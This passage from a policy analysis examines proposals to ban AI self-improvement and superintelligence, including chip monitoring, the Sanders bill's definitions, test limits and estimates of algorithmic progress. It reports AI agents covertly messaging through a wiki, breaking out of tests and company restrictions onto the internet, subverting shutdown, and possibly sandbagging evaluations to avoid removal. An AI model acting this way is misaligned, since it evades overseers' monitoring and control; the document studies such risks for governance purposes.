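An H100 running at half speed does about 10^15 operations per second, so around 70 of them would be enough. OpenAI's model was probably much larger, and chips often run below half speed when they serve a model. But inspectors could miss even a cluster ten times as large, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. AI research would take more computing power than a mathematical proof, because the agents would also have to train models to test their ideas.

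Finding the chips would not show what the agents were doing. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 this seemed a minor problem to them, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could contribute much. METR's estimate, fifteen months later, suggests that the problem is no longer minor.

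Inspectors at a known company could read its logs of what its agents did, but those logs may omit what the agents did elsewhere. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a covert message board. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got into outside networks.

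The company also decides what to show. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much of their computing power goes to research done by AI, though LawAI's advice on the law encourages technical staff to press their employers to do so. SB 27 would make the largest companies publish how they divide their computing power. But Lifland and colleagues point out that each company could choose its own method of counting, and that nobody independent would have to check the figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the limit took effect. Records of chip use are therefore promising evidence only if someone outside the company can inspect the chips and the records together.

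### What scientists would have to accept

A ban on AI research by humans would put thousands of scientists under observation, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor their work. They argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence, with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they would keep the powers narrow and transparent and share control between countries.

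This reply should satisfy someone who expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts it is coming would be accepting real surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur. The protections would also be weakest where people needed them most. A scientist in a dictatorship could hardly refuse an interview, and might not believe a promise that the state would never punish whistleblowers. Banning only automated research would require much less surveillance of people, since inspectors would mainly examine companies' machines and records.

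Restrictions could also hold back research on making AI safe. Article VIII does not ban safety research as a category, but the same method often improves both safety and capability. Training a model on people's rankings of its answers, for example, makes it easier to direct and more useful. The MIRI draft would let safety researchers keep studying existing models, but they could not test their methods on stronger ones.

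One version of this objection is that AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems capable of such research might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to use. People would also need some way to get honest work out of systems they could not yet trust. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after safety researchers had a record of success spanning several years, along with other safeguards. That record would probably be hard to build without ever working on more capable models, so some supervised exception seems necessary. SB 27 is less restrictive here, because a company could use a new model for safety and security work during the waiting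 period.

### Countries outside the agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to comply. As a last resort, their draft agreement would allow members to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force.

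These measures are much better suited to data centres than to research. A small team working on a new theory has no large building to disable, and intelligence about it is likely to be poor. Yet the draft lists violations of Article VIII among the grounds for such action, so a government could cite suspected research towards superintelligence to justify an attack. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it met those conditions.

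LawAI looks for terms that China might accept voluntarily, and discusses a partial ban on RSI that would limit the use of AI systems to improve AI algorithms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a similar speed limit on RSI, but would combine it with controls on the chips China can buy. LawAI argues that China would have no reason to accept that combination. China has fewer chips than the United States, but it can still hope that AI-run research will produce methods efficient enough to close the gap. If it accepted the ban while the chip controls remained, it would give up its best chance of catching up and stay permanently behind.

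LawAI therefore proposes that the United States offer China equal access to the world's chips in exchange for a ban on RSI. Until then, the United States would keep its export controls so that it has something to trade. It would need to be confident before making the deal that it could detect violations, because if it caught China cheating, it could stop further sales but could not take back the chips it had already sold. China could use those chips to run automated AI researchers.

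## Can a law define the capability at which work must stop?

Before the United States and China could trade chips for a ban on recursive self-improvement, someone would have to define the term. A ban on superintelligence needs a definition too. Either definition would be a capability threshold, a stopping point that depends on what an AI system can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would put such thresholds into criminal law.

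### What the bill would forbid

The Sanders bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would qualify if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations, would stop immediately and stay paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

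The bill also bans some systems well short of superintelligence, and this part matters most for research. Reason reports that the ban applies to systems with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill names six such traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The ban would cover dangerous abilities, for example subverting shutdown commands, according to the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

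The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits. It counts use inside the company as deployment, so it covers the weeks before release, which other laws tend to miss. The ban on possession could also make it a crime just to download a model's weights.

The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the maximum sentence would be 20 years in prison "in some cases". Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

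The recklessness test partly answers the complaint that researchers can't foresee what their ideas will do. A programmer whose edit unexpectedly gave a model one of the six traits would not have been reckless in making the edit. But once tests had revealed the trait, keeping the model would be a knowing decision. In practice, the stopping point would often be when the developer discovered the trait.

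### How definitions of superintelligence differ

A small change in wording can greatly change which systems a law covers. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By Stan's and Cappelletti's accounts, the bill introduced three weeks later covers systems that exceed human performance. An AI exactly as good as a typical adult at everything would meet the earlier definition but not the first part of the later one.

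The letter that Russell signed in October 2025 set the threshold much higher, at AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another Sanders bill, quotes the letter's demand for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety, and strong public support. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a similar definition, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

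Suppose examiners compare a system with people on 100 tasks, and it does better on 70, equally well on 20 and worse on 10. It would count as superintelligent under a definition that requires it to beat people on "most domains or tasks", but not under one that requires "essentially all" or "all". The score also depends on which tasks the examiners choose. Even fairly old software would look superhuman on a list full of arithmetic and memory tests, but not on a list of year-long projects. The examiners would also have to decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. A system that beat the average adult on 70 tasks might beat the specialists on only 20.

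An open letter from 2023 called on laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", using the leading model of the time as the benchmark instead of human ability. Anyone could try GPT-4, so the benchmark was fairly clear. But a company could not know before training its next model whether it would be more powerful, and would probably have had to compare the computing power used instead.

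A definition can be less precise when less depends on it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's bill S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Companies can easily tell whether they are taking part. The bill treats superintelligence mainly as something for the testers to look out for. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, so a brilliant system that only answered short questions might not qualify.

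Hawley's bill would require officials to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. A poor definition of superintelligence could therefore make their report to Congress misleading, but nobody would go to prison because of it.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to; or can disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
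| S. 5493 as introduced | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks; or can destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| S. 2938 | Includes operating autonomously for long periods | Federal testing and advice to Congress |
| Future of Life Institute letter | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Call for a ban until it is safe and has public support |
| MIRI draft treaty | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Limits on chips, training and research long before that point |

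The MIRI draft depends less on its definition than S. 5493 does, because most of its limits apply to chips and FLOP. Neither draft relies only on identifying superintelligence itself. A British bill would likewise prohibit superintelligence and "monitor and restrict the precursors", according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

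### Does the American bill already cover today's models?

Reason mainly objects that S. 5493 would outlaw AI systems that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, and one trait is enough for a violation.

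In court, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular model had the trait, and a press release would not settle that. Proving it looks fairly easy for hacking. After OpenAI's agent broke out of its test and into Hugging Face, the company could hardly deny that at least one of its models had the ability. Such incidents also make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about the risk, which weakens the protection the recklessness test gives them.

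The sponsors could reply that they intend to cover today's models because they want to stop frontier development anyway. This works as a defence of the pause, but the pause is supposed to end. If the ban on precursor traits remained in force afterwards, companies with charters might be unable to lawfully build the systems they were chartered to build.

The summary of 3 September suggests that the sponsors intended milder treatment for existing models. The new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, and only superintelligence would have to be destroyed. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on possession unless companies get some time to comply. It may also be impossible to remove such capabilities without ruining the product. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, acquired its hacking skill from training in coding,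 reasoning and autonomous work, the same abilities customers pay for.

### Can anyone measure "greatly accelerate"?

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving is a useful test of the first precursor trait. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to check success.

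Even if the factor of two is exactly right, "most" could mean anything from half to all of the increase. If the old rate of improvement was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5, so AI made progress between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. The bill gives no number for "greatly", so a court could reasonably decide either way.

Researchers were already using AI during the baseline period, so the comparison leaves out whatever help it gave them. Well-specified tasks are also only part of research. A model may get much better at speeding up a given piece of code without getting better at choosing which experiment to run.

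A bigger difficulty is that METR's estimate describes a company's research, whereas the bill is about a trait of a system. The economist Benjamin Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). The bottlenecks depend largely on where people use the model. In the simplest case, where AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people and the rest takes as long as before,

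speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k).

Suppose a model works ten times as fast as people. In a laboratory with plenty of chips, it might take over 80 percent of the work and make research 3.6 times as fast. In a laboratory that spends half its time waiting for training runs to finish, the same model can take over at most 50 percent of the work, which makes research 1.8 times as fast. If the law required work to stop once a model doubled the speed of research, only the first laboratory would have to stop. It could get back under the limit by giving up some of its chips, without changing the model.

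Legislators could choose a number and a standard test, which would be better than an adverb. But AI's actual effect on research can be measured only after months of faster research, and someone then has to estimate how quickly the company would have moved without AI. A government could use METR's method, or something like it, to find out that research was accelerating, but a developer deciding whether it may start a model the next day needs something it can check that day.

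Reason points out that "automate" needs no adverb, but the word could mean doing all of the research or only part of it. Few people would say that today's systems do all of it, while the second meaning would cover even a chatbot that fixes a line of training code.

### Banning outcomes or banning precursors

Some proposals would ban whatever could lead to human extinction, which avoids having to measure intelligence. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, points out in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that a rule defined only by the final outcome cannot apply until that outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

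The second part of S. 5493's definition is slightly better because it refers to the ability to destroy or disempower humanity rather than to the event. But no laboratory can safely test for that ability, so prosecutors would have to argue from precursor abilities, such as hacking or long-term planning.

Hernández would ban the precursors, with precise thresholds and strict liability for having a system in a forbidden state. Her examples, meant only as illustrations, are autonomous replication (an AI copying itself and keeping itself running without help), acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception. She points out that other laws already work this way. Under European data protection law, for example, regulators can fine companies for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data.

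Strict liability would give developers more reason to test, because ignorance would be no defence. A careful company would want to test small versions of its model early and often. Under a recklessness test, a company that never looks for a dangerous trait is harder to convict, since it can say it didn't know.

The drawback is that somebody could break the law by making a discovery that nobody could have predicted. Many people would accept a fine for that, but not 20 years in prison. American export law, another of Hernández's examples, treats the two penalties in roughly this way. The government can fine a seller that broke the rules by accident, but a prison sentence requires a wilful violation. Hernández has little faith in fines. She expects companies to treat them as a cost of doing business and to behave as multinationals do with tax, staying just within the letter of the law while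 avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to achieve. It might be sensible to hold the company strictly liable, with the loss of its charter as the penalty, and to imprison only people who were at least reckless.

She takes nuclear arms control as her model for precise thresholds, listing 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Governments can agree on exact numbers like these, but the numbers are not really bans. International inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure to decide how much missing plutonium they need to be able to detect, and some countries legally own tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from an arrangement that restricts exports.

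Nobody has a unit for deception that gives the same result whoever measures it, as the kilogram does for plutonium. A legislature could write "deceives its operators in more than 1 percent of standard tests", but the result would depend on the tests, and a company could train its model to pass them. Hernández wants to avoid crude proxies such as computing power because companies will find ways around them, but her own thresholds would have the same problem. A developer also couldn't work out before training whether a model would cross them, as it can with a threshold set in FLOP.

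### Four cases

The table compares how S. 5493 and both versions of MIRI's Article VIII would apply to particular pieces of work. The version in the paper covers significant advances and dramatic savings in computing power, and the one on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book is broader.

| Case | S. 5493 | MIRI, paper | MIRI, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer paper, June 2017 | No | Unclear | Probably |
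| Proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Not the proof, but perhaps the AI that found it | Only if it saves a lot of computing in practice | Only if it saves any computing in practice |
| Making chip code 5 percent faster | No | No | Yes |
| A coding assistant inside an AI laboratory | Probably | Not in itself | Not in itself |

The transformer paper falls outside S. 5493 because the bill bans systems, and the paper describes a design. The researchers also trained some models, but these translated sentences and could not hack computers or do research. A prosecutor might argue that the six traits are only examples and that the design itself "could lead to" superintelligence. That argument looks quite good in hindsight, but nobody could have proved it in June 2017, and the researchers could hardly have been reckless about a risk that almost nobody saw.

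Limits on computing power would have missed the paper too. The team trained its larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/400 of the amount at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring. Article VIII would have been more likely to catch it, because the paper reported better translations for much less training. But officials applying the version in the paper would have had to recognise what looked like an improvement in machine translation as a dramatic advance in general-purpose AI. This is a real example of Russell's whiteboard problem, and only the broadest of the three texts offers a reasonable way to deal with it.

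OpenAI's mathematical result raises a different difficulty. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). The method taught in schools takes about n^3. For n = 10,000, a realistic size for a large language model, n^3 is a trillion operations and n^2.25 is a billion.

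Training won't necessarily become a thousand times cheaper, because an exponent leaves out a constant. If the new method takes c × n^2.25 operations, it beats the school method only when

c < n^0.75.

For n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 1,000. If c were a million, the new method would be slower for every matrix in the model, and there would be no reason for Article VIII to cover it. If c were 10, the method could be one of the most important efficiency gains in the history of AI. An official would need to know c and how well the method runs on real chips before deciding whether to suppress the theorem.

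The other half of the result is a proof that no method can do better than 9/4. The proof can't make training faster, so banning it would protect nobody. It might save a forbidden project some time by showing which improvements are impossible, but no draft bans work for that reason.

S. 5493 may cover the AI system that proved the theorem, though not the theorem itself. If a system can settle a question that researchers had worked on for decades, about the calculation that AI training depends on, that looks like strong evidence that it can accelerate AI research. Having the system would then be the offence, whether or not it had ever proved anything useful for AI.

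The chip code is the most ordinary of the four. An engineer rewrites a small program so that each training step takes slightly less time. S. 5493 would not cover this by itself, though the engineer would have to stop during the pause if the program was for an advanced system. The MIRI paper's version would allow a gain of 5 percent because it is not dramatic, but 23 such gains, each allowed on its own, would together triple the speed. The website's version avoids this problem by covering every improvement, so it would ban work that many engineers do every week.

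The coding assistant reverses the pattern. By the sponsors' description, it probably has the first precursor trait, so under S. 5493 the laboratory could not use or even keep it. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models but would restrict the research they did with them. Using an assistant to help build a website would be legal in both versions, but using one to help invent a new training method would be restricted research.

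### Vague words, changing lists and forbidden behaviour

Defenders of these laws can fairly say that critics expect too much precision. tsvibt asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are really a problem, given that the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care, and most people stay well clear of conduct that might be illegal because they don't want to be the test case.

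Hernández replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a wrong decision about AGI. That is a good reason to fear letting a dangerous system through, but a weaker objection to vagueness. A vague ban with severe penalties may frighten companies away from a wide range of work near the line, which people who fear extinction would welcome. The burden would fall on everyone else working in that range. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so they might be more likely to reject the phrase "could lead to" in a law that carries a prison sentence than in a licensing rule.

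Another reply is that officials can keep the details up to date. Congress could define a dangerous system in general terms and let the new department publish a list of tests and scores for developers to check. Hawley's bill already requires yearly updates to a plan for federal oversight. But yearly updates are slow if models are improving as fast as METR estimates, and a list can only include abilities that somebody has thought of.

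A law could also name behaviour instead of capability. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does something like this by forbidding practices such as social scoring and manipulation that causes harm, but as Hernández notes, companies may still build such systems internally. A red line for advanced AI could apply inside the company. For example, the law could require a developer to switch off any system that blocks an attempt to shut it down or enters a computer without permission, and to keep it off until an inspector agrees to a restart. Nobody would have to decide how intelligent the system is. Hawley's bill calls one such behaviour "scheming", meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators.

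Companies' own promises to stop mostly depended on whether abilities had outgrown safeguards. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Such a promise can adapt as safeguards improve, but it leaves the company to judge its own safeguards. A test of whether an agent entered somebody else's network would depend on a fact instead.

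A behavioural line works only if someone notices when it is crossed. According to Sanders's office, in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Almost any sensible rule about behaviour would have required OpenAI to stop them, but the company took nearly two weeks to find out and could not have acted on the rule before then.

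Even with perfect monitoring, a rule triggered by behaviour can stop work only after the forbidden behaviour has happened. That is acceptable if early misbehaviour is minor, and it works especially well in a sealed test, where a model can try to escape without reaching anything. It doesn't help if the first serious misbehaviour is also the decisive one. Behaviour is therefore a good trigger for halting a system that has gone wrong, but it can't replace some limit on what developers build.

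### What a test can miss

Any capability threshold depends on tests, and tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that hacks into a practice network has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it the wrong instructions, too little time or poor tools.

Rare successes are especially easy to miss. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that testers see no success in n attempts is

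(1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes. They would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Someone who later makes 1,000 attempts with the released model will almost certainly succeed at least once, and an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt takes the model several days, even 300 could be slow and expensive.

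The earlier wording of the Sanders–Casar definition included systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. This partly addresses Howard's point that tests on an original model guarantee nothing about altered versions. But testers can try only a few of the possible modifications, and what counts as easy changes as people invent better methods. A developer's system could pass every test in March and fall under the ban by June because someone else had published a new technique.

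A model might also deliberately do badly if it can tell that it is being tested, particularly if a good score would lead to its removal. Hawley's bill includes sensible precautions, such as blind evaluations and attacks by testers as skilled as real criminals. These would make a false pass less likely, but they would not help find an ability that the testers had not thought to look for.

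## How much of AI progress comes from ideas and how much from hardware?

Legislators can limit computing power without having to define or test for dangerous abilities. But better methods may gradually make such a limit less effective, which is the main argument for restricting research too. That argument is weaker if most new methods help only in very large training runs, because a limit on those runs then also blocks much of the benefit of new methods.

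Hardware and methods have both improved quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while methods have become roughly two to six times more efficient each year. The efficiency figure is much less certain, because researchers can count the operations in a training run but have to infer how much computation a better method saves.

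### How researchers measure better methods

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the FLOP needed to reach a certain score. A method that halves the FLOP needed has a gain of 2. Most estimates include better training data as well as better mathematics, because the two are hard to separate.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known early estimate. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the words in standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation in which the error falls as the number of weights, P, and the amount of training text, D, increase:

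error = A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β.

They modeled progress by assuming that better methods have the same effect as increasing P and D by a fixed percentage each year. On that assumption, the computing power needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The transformer alone was equivalent to having about 7.2 times as much computing power, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the plausible range was 3.3 to 45.7 times.

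Hardware still mattered more over this period. The computing power used for training grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, while the trend in methods implied a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues separately attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to greater scale and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. They also warned that they had never directly observed a gain close to 22,000-fold, and had no compelling evidence that a tiny model with modern methods could match a huge old one.

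One weakness of the equation is its assumption that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and concedes that the true rate could be much slower or faster.

A second approach measures broader abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Two models need not have taken the same test as long as other models link the tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The group then separated computing power from methods with the equation

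ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much extra computing power helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and getting the same improvement from computing power alone would have taken

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much.

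The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. In the Epoch AI post, Ho's best guess, which includes the later phases of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

These estimates all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small run as in a large one. The 2024 study also tried equations without this assumption, which fit the data almost as well. The 2025 study had too little data to check the assumption.

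### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by training small models with old and new methods. First they took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the schedule for shrinking the step size. Most of the newer components gave a gain of less than 2x. Because the improvements overlapped, combining them with the switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, gave a gain of 7.9x rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

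The group then trained an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer, with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. For each design, they fitted a curve to the part of the error that training can remove:

removable error = A ÷ C^α,

where C is the training FLOP. A higher α means that extra computing power helps more.

| Design | α |
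|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers improve with scale at almost the same rate and the LSTM improves much more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grows. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies that advantage by two to three. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At typical 2017 training budgets, the ratio would have been about 77.

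A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 recipe, Kaplan scaling, put most of any increase into a larger model. The 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increases both equally, and its advantage over the older recipe is greater in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas. They assumed that developers had been following the older recipe, but nobody knows for certain whether they were.

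For a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains since 2012 multiply to

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400,

or 3,360 before rounding. Because gains multiply, the group compared their logarithms to work out how much each contributed. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total and the transformer alone for 72 percent. Over the whole period, progress averaged 2.1-fold a year.

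Progress was much slower at small scale. The methods the group tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold, and the total stayed below 100-fold even after adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might have been only about 20-fold. Hardware improves about 32-fold in a decade if it follows Moore's law, so someone training very small models may have benefited more from better chips than from better ideas.

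The exact totals are uncertain. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. If the gap between the exponents for the transformer and the LSTM were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and another version of this check gives an even wider range. The largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so the totals required extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale looks more secure, because it held in all of these checks.

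Scale may matter even more than the paper suggests. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, halve the computing power needed at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a gain of a factor of 7, and the other a factor of 20. The advantage of OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices also grows with the size of the matrices.

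The evidence on more recent methods is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether the benefit of extra computing power changed after 2023. Extra computing power seemed to help slightly more in later models, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is compatible with the experiments, since the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe both came before 2023. But if newer methods help equally at every scale, a fixed limit will go out of date faster than the history of the transformer suggests.

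### How quickly would a fixed limit go out of date?

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the law forbids training runs above 10^24, as the MIRI draft would. The ability comes within the limit once better methods have cut the requirement a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this takes

log(100) ÷ log(r) years.

The lowest rate in the table, about 9 percent a year, is for the part of the gain that does not depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates this rate from the first version of the Gundlach results.

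| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate cited by Barnett | 60-fold | 1.1 years |
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Scale-independent part only | 1.09-fold | About 50 years |

None of these rates is a safe basis for a forecast. If nobody invented anything new but developers kept training larger transformers, their models would seem to become about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, but would show no progress compared with ordinary transformers. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would get none of the gains that depend on larger runs, so the threefold and 2.1-fold rates may exaggerate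 how fast a limit goes out of date.

The 50-year figure is probably much too reassuring. A run at the MIRI limit uses 100 million times as much compute as an experiment with 10^16 FLOP, so a method that helps little in the experiment could still work very well at a scale the law allows. Another design with as large an advantage as the transformer had in 2017 would also cut the compute needed almost a hundredfold at once.

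### Would a limit on training also slow research?

Gundlach and colleagues expect that if most gains depend on scale, limits on computing power would slow progress in methods too. Existing methods would stop becoming more valuable, and researchers would have more trouble recognising good new ones. Josephson similarly argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

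Scher and colleagues justified a ban on research partly by assuming that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall came from larger training runs, a cap on training would stay effective for longer than Scher and colleagues thought, and there would be less need for a ban.

The same reasoning counts against letting training runs grow while trying to hold back new methods. A proposal called AI 2040 would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in methods. Forethought doubts this would work, because good ideas become easier to notice as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and somebody would probably notice. Limiting research therefore seems to depend on limiting hardware more than the reverse.

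But a cap on large runs would not necessarily prevent discoveries. The training runs behind the original transformer paper were too small to require monitoring even under the MIRI draft, but large enough to show the design's advantage. A cap would not have prevented the transformer's invention, though it would have limited what developers could later do with it.

Researchers might also look for different methods under a limit on computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that existing methods may suit large runs because developers were paying for large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that work best with little computing power. If a law limited everyone to 10^24 FLOP, people would start looking for them, as some academic laboratories already do.

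Some evidence suggests that such a search could succeed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and fairly low level of ability. Some of the drop may come from code that makes better use of a chip rather than from a reduction in FLOP, but the figure makes it hard to argue that small runs have little room for improvement.

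New methods may take a while to reach people who want to evade the law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies can keep their methods secret, which slows progress for developers with small budgets. Those developers would still catch up in the long run if methods that everyone can use kept improving. Secrecy could therefore make a limit last longer, but not permanently.

### What automated research would change

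Past rates of progress mostly reflect work by people. If AI systems do more of the research, better methods may arrive much faster even if the number of chips stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress keep speeding up without more staff or computing power.

In their model, research improves methods, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. The acceleration sustains itself if

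(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of methods on ability) > 1.

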